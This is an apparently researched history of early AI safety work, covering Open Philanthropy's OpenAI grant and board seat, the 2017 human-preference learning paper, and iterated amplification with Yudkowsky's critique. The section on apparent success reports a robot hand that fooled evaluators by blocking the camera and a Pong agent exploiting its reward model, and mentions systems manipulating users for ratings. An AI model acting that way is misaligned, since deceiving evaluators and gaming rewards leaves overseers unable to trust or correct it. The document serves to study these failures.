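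MIRI's new grant was $1.25 million a year, one eighth of the $10 million a year that OpenAI received. But Open Philanthropy was aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which implies that $10 million would have been about four times MIRI's whole budget. It was roughly a third of OpenAI's spending in 2017. Open Philanthropy was often reluctant to provide too large a share of any organisation's money, so part of the gap reflects how small MIRI was. Further grants in 2019 and 2020 brought its general support for MIRI to about $14.6 million, nearly half of what it had committed to OpenAI.

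Open Philanthropy also judged the two grants by different criteria. For MIRI, it asked whether the research was any good and looked for an outside expert who could judge it. For OpenAI, it asked mainly whether the organisation would be important and whether Karnofsky could influence it. The grant amounts therefore don't show that Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI was doing better safety research than MIRI.

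### Karnofsky's ties to the safety team

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano were both its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Amodei and Christiano were more or less OpenAI's entire safety team at the time.

Open Philanthropy relied heavily on its technical advisers' views in choosing OpenAI and DeepMind. It did not say which advisers it meant, but at least two of them worked for OpenAI, which received the grant. It also consulted other laboratories and safety groups before deciding. Because of these ties, the grant was not an independent verdict on OpenAI or its safety team. The ties don't show that the judgment was wrong, and on OpenAI's importance it looks right in hindsight.

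The conflict arguably became more serious once Karnofsky joined the board, because he was overseeing safety work led by his future brother-in-law. He would have heard about problems sooner than most directors but might have found it harder to criticise the team. The grant does not explain why Amodei and Christiano went to OpenAI, because both were already there.

In an April 2017 comment on Ben Hoffman's blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Sarah Constantin wrote, "From the outside, this looks like nepotism." She accepted that funders will find grant candidates through friends, but thought they should use impersonal criteria to choose between them. A funder that pays for influence also has trouble showing the public what it achieved, because the influence happens in private.

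The blogger Aceso Under Glass, a friend of Amodei's, replied that grants should go wherever they will change the most, rather than being awarded like prizes in a fair competition. The other major AI developers were companies or government bodies, which could not accept donations. This reasonably explains why the money went to OpenAI and not DeepMind, but it doesn't address Constantin's worry about accountability. Hoffman was not much troubled by the friendships, since the MIRI grant had also involved plenty of conflicts of interest. He was more worried by the strategy of trying to influence whoever already had the most money by giving them more.

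### Hoffman's case against OpenAI

Hoffman argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research was leading towards superintelligence. If it was, OpenAI had given DeepMind a close competitor. A laboratory with a comfortable lead has time to stop and check its work, but two rivals may skip safety steps because each trusts itself more than the other. Publishing OpenAI's results would also help new competitors who might care less about safety.

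Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's research was not leading there. In that case, he argued, OpenAI was diverting money, attention and talent from places like MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute that worked directly on the long-term problem. It was also using up a good part of Karnofsky's time for AI safety.

Several commenters objected that there had never been a two-way race. Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large AI research groups before OpenAI existed. Another commenter thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had done far more to stir up competition, especially in Asia. Hoffman conceded that he might have overestimated DeepMind.

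Christiano also replied, speaking only for himself. He agreed that, other things being equal, coordination gets harder as the number of groups grows, but thought a sufficiently well-intentioned newcomer was nearly as likely to improve it. He asked Hoffman whether, if he were Elon Musk and believed that Google and DeepMind would probably do something destructive, it would make sense to stay out just because one more laboratory makes coordination harder. Christiano thought the real disagreement was over whether OpenAI would be more committed to a good outcome than its rivals. On openness, he expected future competition to depend much more on computing hardware and researchers than on access to 2017 research results.

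In response to the charge of distraction, Christiano stood by his argument for working on alignment with ordinary machine learning, but he agreed that OpenAI was "not investing much in alignment" at the time. Christiano was half of the safety team, so his agreement supports Hoffman's view that the grant mostly helped an organisation doing something else. Open Philanthropy could have answered that OpenAI therefore needed a director who would push for more alignment work.

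They also disagreed about what kind of research would help. Hoffman thought MIRI was probably right that AGI would need a qualitatively different kind of safety work. If so, people at OpenAI would be solving an easier problem and calling it the hard one. Constantin added that machine-learning researchers have a career incentive to believe their existing tools are enough. Christiano replied that, as far as he could tell, MIRI considered the problem he was working on impossible, not too easy. He gave his own approach about a 50% chance of working, and thought researchers should try the easy approaches extensively before rallying everyone behind a very hard one.

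Another commenter, Jeffrey Ladish, made the best case for safety researchers working at OpenAI. He argued that whoever built AGI would need to take safety research seriously, and that machine-learning researchers listen to people who have advanced their field, a kind of credibility that MIRI and the Oxford institute could not earn. Hoffman replied to a similar comment that it is no use if researchers merely repeat respectable words about safety, because some of them have to do the work.

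### The price of the seat and the pace of OpenAI's research

Later in April, Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy had given more than money for the seat. Some people thought it was a bargain, since $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI was supposed to have. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI was giving up a board seat for so little money, it must have been getting something else, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's public support. He worried that a year later, people deciding where to give money for AI safety would take the grant as an endorsement.

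But the $1 billion was only a pledge, and OpenAI received far less. One commenter suggested at the time that the grant might be a larger share of OpenAI's available cash than it seemed. Hoffman replied that his first objection would then apply again, because Open Philanthropy would be substantially expanding an organisation that made AI more dangerous. His two objections conflict, since the grant can't have been both trivial and a major source of funds. The tax returns suggest that the money mattered more than he had assumed.

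His worry about endorsement was still reasonable. Open Philanthropy had limited its first grant to MIRI because it worried that giving more than $500,000 might signal too strong an endorsement. By that standard, giving OpenAI $30 million and a board member probably signalled an endorsement too.

In a later online discussion, Moskovitz disputed that OpenAI had sold the seat. He said that young organisations normally offer board seats to their major backers, and that Sam Altman had treated the offer more as an invitation to take part, which he wouldn't have minded being declined. This fits Hoffman's view that OpenAI was not mainly after the money. It doesn't show that OpenAI wanted respectability, since Altman may just have wanted Karnofsky's advice.

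Moskovitz was also quite sceptical that the grant had sped up OpenAI, and hoped it had slowed it down. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have either run short of money sooner and created its for-profit company before 2019, or received more from its other early donors. He saw essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to get started.

Someone arguing with Moskovitz compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model. With those made-up numbers, $30 million would give about a 26% chance of at least one success. Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad because, in his experience, investors will fund a lab on the strength of a good story and smaller milestones. The disagreement depends on whether OpenAI could easily have replaced the money.

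Events later in 2017 suggest that OpenAI could have managed without the grant, though perhaps not comfortably. According to OpenAI, Musk withheld funding late that year during negotiations over a for-profit company, and Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, stepped in to cover salaries and operations. OpenAI needed cash within a year of the grant, so another $10 million a year must have been useful, but it also had at least one wealthy supporter willing to fill a gap. The grant probably accelerated OpenAI a little or not at all, and Moskovitz offered no direct evidence that it slowed anything down. Open Philanthropy's endorsement may have had a larger effect than its money if it encouraged people who worried about AI risk to take jobs at OpenAI, including jobs in capabilities research.

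### How the seat ended and what it achieved

John Loeber pieced together the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. At the end of 2017 Karnofsky was one of six directors, and the only one who had neither founded OpenAI nor worked there. By the end of 2020 he was one of eight.

Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board after the three-year grant ended and resigned in autumn 2021. He cited a potential conflict of interest, since his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping her brother start Anthropic, a competitor to OpenAI. Nobody announced the resignation at the time, and OpenAI removed his name from its website between October and November. Helen Toner, whom he had once managed at Open Philanthropy, had joined the board that September and succeeded him, according to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her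 Side*. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked her. A reader replied that Open Philanthropy's claim to the seat had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky might have nominated Toner but could not have forced the choice. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy (Fortune, 2025).

Karnofsky has defended the grant in general terms. In an interview with Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he accepted that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He said taking part in OpenAI's early decisions had brought benefits, but did not name a decision he had changed.

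Moskovitz was not much more specific. He said Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to tell what difference any one director makes, and that he wasn't sure how much anyone could legally disclose. Constantin had predicted this difficulty in 2017. The seat may have done a lot of good, but the public has little evidence beyond what its funders and Karnofsky have said.

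A failed attempt to remove Altman offers some evidence about the limits of the board's power. According to a news report that Willison quotes in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, the researchers who went on to form Anthropic tried to get the board to push Altman out. Three people familiar with the attempt said the researchers failed and then left. Karnofsky was a director at the time, but the report did not describe what he did.

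In November 2023, Toner and three other directors removed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive within days, and Toner lost her board seat.

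## Learning from human preferences, 2017

OpenAI's safety team published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) in June 2017, three months after Open Philanthropy recommended its grant to OpenAI. The researchers trained simulated robots and game-playing agents without giving them a reward function. Instead, people chose between video clips of the agents' behavior, and one simulated robot learned to do backflips this way. The work was Christiano's first project at OpenAI and an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Three of the paper's six authors worked at DeepMind.

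A person can easily recognise a backflip, but cannot demonstrate one on a one-legged robot and will struggle to describe one in a formula. Someone could watch the robot and hand out rewards, but reinforcement learning systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying people to watch it all would have been too expensive. The team therefore trained a second neural network to predict which behaviour a person would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward.

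### How the method works

The agent starts by acting at random in a simulator. From time to time, the program picks two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls it a tie, or answers "can't tell". The reward model, a second network, learns from all the answers so far to assign a reward to each moment of behaviour. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise this predicted reward. As the agent improves, it does new things, and the person compares clips of those too.

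The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than numerical scores. To learn from a comparison, the program needs a rule connecting rewards to choices. Let R₁ be the sum of the rewards that the model predicts over the first clip, and R₂ the sum over the second. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

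where exp(R) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power R.

Suppose the model gives the first clip a total of 2 and the second a total of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

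Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives high probabilities to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if the person picks the second. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, and the program discards "can't tell" answers.

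People also make careless mistakes, even when one clip is obviously better. The team therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, which lowers the 73% in the example to about 71%. This caps the model's confidence in any predicted choice at 95%, which limits how much one mistaken answer can distort the rewards.

The team usually trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their predictions. The program then chose the pairs of clips on which the three models' predictions differed most, since a person's answer should be most informative there. This method was only a rough guide, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

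### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. They covered the score on the Atari screen. They also changed the robot tasks so that an attempt continued after the robot fell over, because ending it would have given the agent a clue about what it was supposed to do.

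Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made most of the comparisons. They received a sentence or two about each task and, for the Atari games, instructions to play for five minutes first. They then chose the clip in which "better things happen". Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours.

The researchers compared the results with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. They also ran versions in which a program answered every comparison according to the true reward, to separate the method's limits from people's mistakes.

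| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated-robot tasks | 700 for each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 for each | Substantial learning on most games, but often below training on the true reward |
| Backflip | 900 | The robot flips, lands upright and repeats |
| Running on one leg | 800 | The robot moves forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | The agent stays almost level for much of the time, but changes of background confuse it |

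On most of the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as the program's perfect answers to equally useful. They were more useful on one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because Christiano and colleagues had told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Agents trained on 1,400 perfect answers did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success, which made the task easier to learn. In the conference version, they added that the cause might be less interesting, such as small changes in the scale of the rewards.

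The method had more trouble with Atari games. On Pong and BeamRider, a shooting game, training on 3,300 perfect answers worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, but on Breakout and Space Invaders the method never matched the true reward's results. Human answers usually worked about as well as perfect ones or slightly worse. They worked best on Enduro, a driving game in which the player has to overtake other cars. An agent driving at random hardly ever overtakes, so it rarely earns any reward to learn from. The contractors gave the agent credit for merely gaining on the car in front, and it beat the standard algorithm trained on the true reward.

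On Q\*bert, an agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to follow. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in DeepMind's post about the work, *Learning through human feedback*, that the system did not work at all on games like Q\*bert and Breakout. The post is harsher than the paper, in which agents learned a fair amount of Breakout from perfect answers.

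Each result with human answers comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs. Leike told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that the same algorithm can perform very differently when only its random starting point changes. Small differences between the results from people and those from the program therefore mean little. The experiment is good evidence that the method can work with a practical number of comparisons, but weaker evidence of how well it works on any one task.

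The method is meant for tasks like the backflip, for which nobody had a reward function. The researchers made the 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray described spending two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. Their formula rewarded backward rotation, with extra terms for height and movement. It also produced a backflip, but one they thought was much less elegant. They had no independent measure of elegance, though anyone could watch the two videos.

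### When success was only apparent

In another task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so evaluators watching on a screen thought it was holding the object and approved. The reward model may have predicted their approval accurately, but the hand had not grasped anything. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth.

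The agent failed differently in Pong when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. It sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Leike and colleagues explained that the agent kept exploring after the feedback stopped. The reward model then had to score situations unlike those people had compared, and it could score them much too highly. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that neural networks are bad at recognising unfamiliar inputs and give confident answers anyway. Amodei and colleagues had described this problem, distributional shift, a year earlier, and here it led to reward hacking.

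More comparisons can fix the Pong failure if people keep making them during training. They would not have fixed the robot hand's behavior, because the same evaluators, watching from the same camera angle, would have approved the trick again. The white lines worked because the researchers knew what a real grasp was and could see why people were misjudging it. People may be unable to make a similar correction when an AI system's work is too complicated for them to check.

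### Why a theorist wanted this experiment

Christiano cared about AI systems more capable than people, which seem very different from a system that plays Pong. He later explained that the simplest plausible way to align such systems was to train them to take the actions that people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, judged best. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble because people find it hard to judge consequences, and because a system might behave well in training and then do serious damage too quickly for anyone to correct it.

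Most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to before 2017 objected that human judgments cost too much to train anything with, so they took little interest in the deeper problems. In *Efficient feedback*, an essay of his copied on Arbital, he explained why the cost is hard to avoid. Researchers can label a set of photographs once and use it to train many systems. They cannot reuse people's judgments of an agent so easily, because a different agent behaves differently and gets into different situations.

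Christiano's more ambitious ideas, such as amplification, also depended on expensive human judgments, so he could not test them until the basic method was affordable. He told TIME that RLHF was "a very early and natural step" towards a plausible solution. The team tested RLHF on robots and games because reinforcement learning already worked best there, so if an agent failed, the researchers could be fairly sure that the human feedback was the problem.

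Christiano first considered having a program supply all the feedback, to show that the number of comparisons was practical. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that using real people from the start would be more convincing. The all-synthetic version would also have missed the failure most relevant to superhuman AI, because a program with access to the true reward cannot mistake a hand in front of an object for a hand holding it.

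With this experiment, Christiano and colleagues could give the sceptics a clear answer on cost. They estimated that one Atari run took about $25 of computing and, at the US minimum wage, about $36 of labour. Because computing already cost nearly as much as labour, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of human comparisons much further. The DeepMind co-authors, however, thought the number would have to fall before the method could be useful for real-world problems.

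Amodei also hoped the paper would win over his skeptical colleagues at OpenAI. He told Wiblin that it made a little progress on one safety problem, and that researchers still had to worry about AI systems tricking people.

A sceptic could accept all the results and still think that Christiano had chosen the wrong approach, because reducing the human effort needed to judge a system does not help if people cannot judge what a superhuman system is doing. Christiano agreed that this was a real limit, but thought researchers would understand it better by building the simple method and studying how it failed than by arguing about it in advance. The robot hand supports his view to some extent, because it let people see on video the kind of deceptive appearance they had worried about. It does not show whether anyone can fix the same problem in a much more capable system.

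Christiano told Patel in the interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* that RLHF was very simple and would pretty much have happened at some point, so his work on it was "mostly a case of acceleration". He was glad of the practical experience, but did not think it had given him any deep wisdom about turning theory into practice. If he is right, the experiment's value depends largely on how alignment researchers used the time gained by having RLHF earlier, and on whether the experiment also hastened dangerous AI.

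### What a university could have managed

The idea came from universities and other researchers. Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of work on learning from human ratings and rankings, and said they followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and co-authors (2012, 2014). But Akrour's group used much simpler tasks and chose by hand which features of the behaviour the reward could depend on. The 2017 team presented its main contribution as scaling human feedback to deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from raw observations.

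Scaling up required several things, most of which were within a university's reach.

| Ingredient | What the team used | Could a university group have had it in 2017? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators | MuJoCo for robots and the Arcade Learning Environment for Atari, both from before OpenAI existed | Yes |
| Training code | Published algorithms and Google's TensorFlow software | Yes, though getting them to work took skill |
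| Computing | For each Atari run, 16 processors and one graphics chip for about a day | Yes |
| Labellers | Contractors working for up to five hours per task | Yes, with a small budget |
| Experienced engineers | Researchers at two leading laboratories | Only in a few strong groups |

At the team's own rates, one run with human comparisons on each of the seven games cost about $430. That figure leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the many runs needed for the other comparisons, so the whole project cost far more. Still, the project needed far less computing power than OpenAI's later work on Dota 2.

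The best evidence on the engineering is *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018), which describes repeating part of the work as a side project, using a university computer cluster and rented machines. Rahtz expected the project to take three months, but it took about eight. The rented computing cost about $850.

Rahtz spent most of the time debugging. At one point his agents would not learn, and it took him a couple of months to discover that the program was scaling the rewards and images wrongly. The reward model's accuracy had looked fine throughout. Later he reran a simple task he thought he had solved and found that the same settings worked only one time in three. Getting even that task to work took four times as long as writing the first version of the code.

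Rahtz had an easier job than the original team because he knew the method worked and could copy their settings. He also attempted fewer tasks. According to Rahtz and Wild's code repository, also titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, he aimed to reproduce the paper's results on Pong and Enduro and added a simple task with a moving dot. But he was one person working part-time, and a few experienced researchers working full-time at a university could surely have done much more.

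Berkeley was particularly well placed to use the method. John Schulman, Pieter Abbeel and others there had developed the algorithm that the team used to train its robots. Christiano and colleagues noted that their method could be seen as a special case of the Berkeley group's game between a person and a helpful machine, one in which the person can act only by stating preferences. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI later used the method in its research, for which Cody Wild reworked Rahtz's code in spring 2020.

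A laboratory could more easily give a theorist experienced help. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind employed research engineers to build and adjust systems, which freed researchers to think about larger questions. A student like Rahtz had to do both jobs. At OpenAI, Christiano could work with Amodei and Tom Brown, who had more practical experience. An independent institute of theorists could have paid for the computing in this experiment, but would have had to hire people who could make the experiment work.

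### DeepMind's part in the work

Brown worked on the project at OpenAI with Christiano and Amodei, and had moved to Google Brain by the time the conference version appeared. Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded. The two labs published posts about the work a day apart and planned to keep collaborating. In March 2018 Leike said that they were doing follow-up research and that he hoped for closer cooperation.

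DeepMind also worked on the project, so it is hard to argue that only OpenAI could have supported it. DeepMind had its own safety team, more money and at least as much experience with reinforcement learning, and it had developed the algorithm that trained the Atari agents. The author list doesn't show who did what, so we can't tell whether either laboratory would have finished as quickly alone. Christiano and Amodei clearly mattered to the project, but they could have brought the same idea to DeepMind.

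Leike's career closely parallels Christiano's. He concentrated on theory during his PhD in Australia, then went to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to do more of it, but left for DeepMind after about six months. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had come to think experiments were more valuable, because few people were doing them and he found it harder to make progress on safety through theory. He still thought other people should work on theory. At DeepMind, another industrial laboratory, he could do much the same kind of work as Christiano without joining OpenAI.

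## Iterated amplification and its first experiment, 2018

Human feedback fails when people can't tell a good result from a bad one, as happened with the robot hand that only seemed to be holding an object. OpenAI fixed that case by giving people a better view. A better view won't help someone judge a plan for a city's transit system, and seeing how the plan works out could take ten years.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gave further examples. No single person understands economic policy or the security of a large computer network well enough to judge an AI system's work on it. Training on something easier to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, can lead to reward hacking, in which the system manipulates users into giving high ratings.

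As a solution, Christiano proposed iterated amplification, in which the person supervising a model gets help from copies of it. As the model improves, the help improves too, and Christiano hoped this would keep the supervisor ahead of the model.

### Splitting questions and training on the answers

In the amplification step, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines the answers. Christiano gave an example in *Capability amplification*, a post from October 2016. A person asks the model whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, and it answers only "I don't know". The person then asks how to measure solubility, and after that how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water. The model answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. It couldn't put these facts together itself, but the person can, and concludes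 that sugar is about six times as soluble.

In the distillation step, developers train a model on many such questions to give the combined answer straight away, without the person or the smaller questions. The new model is much faster than a person with a team of helpers and, if training goes well, nearly as good. The person then uses copies of it to tackle harder questions. A critic of the scheme, in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, wrote one round as

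A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

where H is the person and A[n] is the model after n rounds.

A puzzle shows how the rounds build on each other. Eight lockers each contain a slip with the number of another locker. Locker 1 leads to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 8, 8 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 4, 4 to 6, and 6 back to 1. The task is to start at locker 1, follow the slips four times, and name the locker reached. The model is given all the slips, but the person has time to open only two lockers.

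In the first round, the person splits the four-step question in half and asks the model where two steps from locker 1 lead, then where two more steps lead from there. The untrained model answers at random, so the person can't solve the four-step puzzle. But the person can solve two-step puzzles alone, by opening locker 1, finding a 5, opening locker 5 and finding a 3. Developers train the model on many two-step answers, with many arrangements of lockers, until it can answer two-step questions directly.

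In the second round, the person splits the four-step question in the same way. The model now answers that two steps from locker 1 lead to 3, and that two steps from 3 lead to 2, so the person correctly answers 2. After training on many such answers, the model can do four steps by itself. The number of steps doubles each round, so ten rounds would be enough for 1,024 steps, and the person would never open more than two lockers.

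Christiano and colleagues wrote that, if everything works, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. The model learns only to reproduce the answers, so it may find a shortcut instead of using the person's method.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way, as Christiano pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). Its neural network suggests moves, and a search program runs the network many times to find a better move than the network would pick alone. Training then teaches the network to pick the better move directly, which makes the next search stronger. Unlike Go, whose rules determine who has won, iterated amplification has no outside test, so the only definition of a good answer is the way the person chooses to split questions and combine the results.

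### Whether hard questions come apart

The method assumes that people can break hard questions into parts that they or the model can handle. Christiano and colleagues argued that the split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do only 10% better than one copy, the developers still have something better to train on. The copies can also work one after another, and they don't have the office politics of human organizations. The researchers cited companies and governments, which often outperform individuals despite such problems, as support for the assumption.

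They described how someone might compare two transit plans by asking copies of the model about each plan's usefulness, cost and risks. The question about usefulness would lead to others about waiting times, breakdowns and which groups of passengers each plan serves badly. Someone would also have to make a value judgment about how to weigh costs today against costs in 20 years. The researchers hoped that the model would learn people's values along with the facts.

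Christiano had already thought of a much harder case in 2016. A group has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each member works for a single day and has never encountered calculus. Nobody would have time to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many people, who would still need to write individual sentences that explained it correctly. He called a limit of this kind an obstruction, meaning a line between weaker and stronger systems that amplification can't cross. He wanted researchers to look for obstructions and ways past them at the same time.

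Researchers can study this assumption without AI by having people play the part of the model, and Ought later ran such trials.

### Whether training preserves alignment

The method also assumes distillation produces a model that is still trying to do what the person wants. A model can match the person's answers during training and then behave badly on unfamiliar questions. Because the next round uses copies of that model as helpers, its faults can affect the answers that train its successor. A reader of Christiano's post on AlphaGo Zero thought making distillation safe was the hardest challenge for the approach.

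In *Prize for probable problems*, where he invited objections, Christiano wrote that it might be impossible to guarantee acceptable behaviour in the worst case. He also thought that even if amplification worked quite well, it might be impossible to achieve "informed oversight", which means giving the overseer enough insight into a model to recognise when it is doing something harmful.

Theorists can analyse these risks on paper, but they need to train models to find out how often distillation goes wrong. Tests on very weak models are unconvincing because those models can't hide anything from their overseers.

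### Five puzzles and a simulated expert

In October 2018 Christiano, Amodei and Buck Shlegeris, then at OpenAI, published the first experiment. They used five kinds of puzzle with known answers, including a larger version of the locker puzzle. They wrote a short program to take the person's place and split every question sensibly.

| Task | What the model sees | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
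|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | 64 items, each pointing to one item | Where do k steps from x lead? | Goes half as far, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | 64 definitions, most of which use earlier ones | What is the value of x? | Looks up the definition and evaluates its two parts | 6,000 |
| Union find | 64 points in separate clusters, each with one labelled point | What is the label of x's cluster? | Finds a point on the way to the label and asks again from there | 20,000 |
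| Shortest path | 64 points joined by 128 one-way links | How far is it from x to y? | Finds the first stop and asks for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | A value of −1, 0 or 1 for every six-digit string of 0s and 1s | What do the values add up to for all strings that fit a pattern? | Fills the first blank with 0, then with 1, and adds the results | 10,000 |

A real person's time would be expensive, so the team wanted to call the program as rarely as possible. They trained a second network to imitate how the program split questions and combined answers. This imitator worked with copies of the main model to answer far more questions than the program had, and the main model learned from those answers. These steps ran at the same time, rather than in separate rounds as in the locker example.

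The shortest-path task shows how the model could improve from a random start. The program queries the model for the first stop on the way from x to y, and the untrained model's answer is a guess. The program then gets a second candidate, either another guess or a random neighbour of x, and checks whether each candidate is next to x. If both are, it uses the model's distance estimates to keep the one that seems closer to y. These choices are slightly better than pure guesses, so training on them slightly improves the model's next guesses.

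The researchers compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, which trains a model on the correct answers. Both methods began with puzzles of size 8 and gradually increased to 64. Amplification solved all five tasks, though it sometimes needed modestly more training steps. It also used about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to generate the answers it trained on. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program and was never given correct answers to the full questions. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states that the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, not to beat it.

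Training could easily have gone wrong, because the model was learning from answers it had helped to produce. To answer a harder question by splitting it into subquestions, the imitator needs several right answers at once. If the model is right 95% of the time on each half of a question, and its mistakes are independent, both halves will be right only about 90% of the time. In the permutation task, the system learned short chains of steps first and longer ones later, and the model's accuracy always stayed a little below that of the model and imitator together. The team used an average of the model's recent versions, rather than the newest one, to answer the imitator's subquestions, because early trials suggested that this made training more stable.

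The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn this way without its errors growing out of control, at least on clean puzzles. It is much weaker evidence for the method's two assumptions. The team chose tasks they already knew how to split, and wrote that the results provided no evidence about whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. A program also makes perfectly consistent decisions, which people don't, so the method would save less human effort in practice. The researchers expected realistic tasks to need many more examples.

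The researchers also couldn't use the puzzles to test whether training would preserve alignment in powerful systems. A model could get a shortest path wrong, but the task gave it no incentive to mislead anyone, and the researchers could check every answer.

### Yudkowsky's objections

The best-known criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who wrote up his doubts about capability amplification in March 2018, before the experiment. Christiano replied to them point by point.

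Yudkowsky argued that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned itself. If good people each carried out one small operation of a huge computation without understanding the whole, he said, their good intentions couldn't influence the result. He thought Christiano's scheme was similar, with many helpers who work for a day, pass messages to one another and never see the whole task.

Christiano agreed that aligned parts can form an unaligned whole, but said his argument didn't assume otherwise. In his view, systems become misaligned because some process inside them is searching hard for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that contained no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat. This is a clearer condition than "the parts are aligned", but he hadn't shown that combining agents this way could produce something much more capable.

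Yudkowsky also gave a task that he thought the scheme couldn't do. If each helper started out knowing arithmetic and could learn algebra by the end of the day, he didn't see how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. They might manage it by blindly carrying out the steps of some smarter program, he argued, but then nobody involved would understand that program well enough to keep it safe. Christiano thought they disagreed about how far thinking can be broken into pieces, and proposed to settle it by experiment. He admitted that inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

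The researchers who wrote the splitting program understood all five puzzles completely, so the experiment did not test whether iterated amplification works on problems that the overseer cannot understand.

Yudkowsky also objected that it is hard to check a program for unwanted behavior. A developer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, but it is much harder to confirm that it isn't also doing something else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky thought that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because it would have only that person's properties. He found this idea exciting, but he thought that exact imitation would take an extremely powerful AI, so developers would have to make a dangerous system safe before they could use the method.

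Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said he wasn't relying on it. He hoped to train imperfect imitators that made plenty of mistakes without pursuing harmful aims. A smarter overseer, made up of several copies of the model, would examine each action for hidden side effects, and other techniques would look for situations in which the model might behave terribly. He called both problems hard and wrote that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if Yudkowsky could persuade him that either was impossible.

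Yudkowsky worried that one version of the scheme would make an AI system a million times slower. Christiano agreed that speed mattered and replied that even a tenfold slowdown would be almost fatal, consistent with his view that safe AI has to compete. Yudkowsky concluded that the method couldn't produce a powerful aligned AI unless someone already had an aligned superintelligence, but he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

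Christiano accepted that the difficulties were real but thought most of them would also affect MIRI's own approach. He thought MIRI's theoretical topics, such as decision theory, put off the main difficulties instead of addressing them. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about what Christiano had shown, since two essential parts of the scheme were still open problems. But this did not make the scheme worse than the alternatives, because neither man could point to a method that was close to working.

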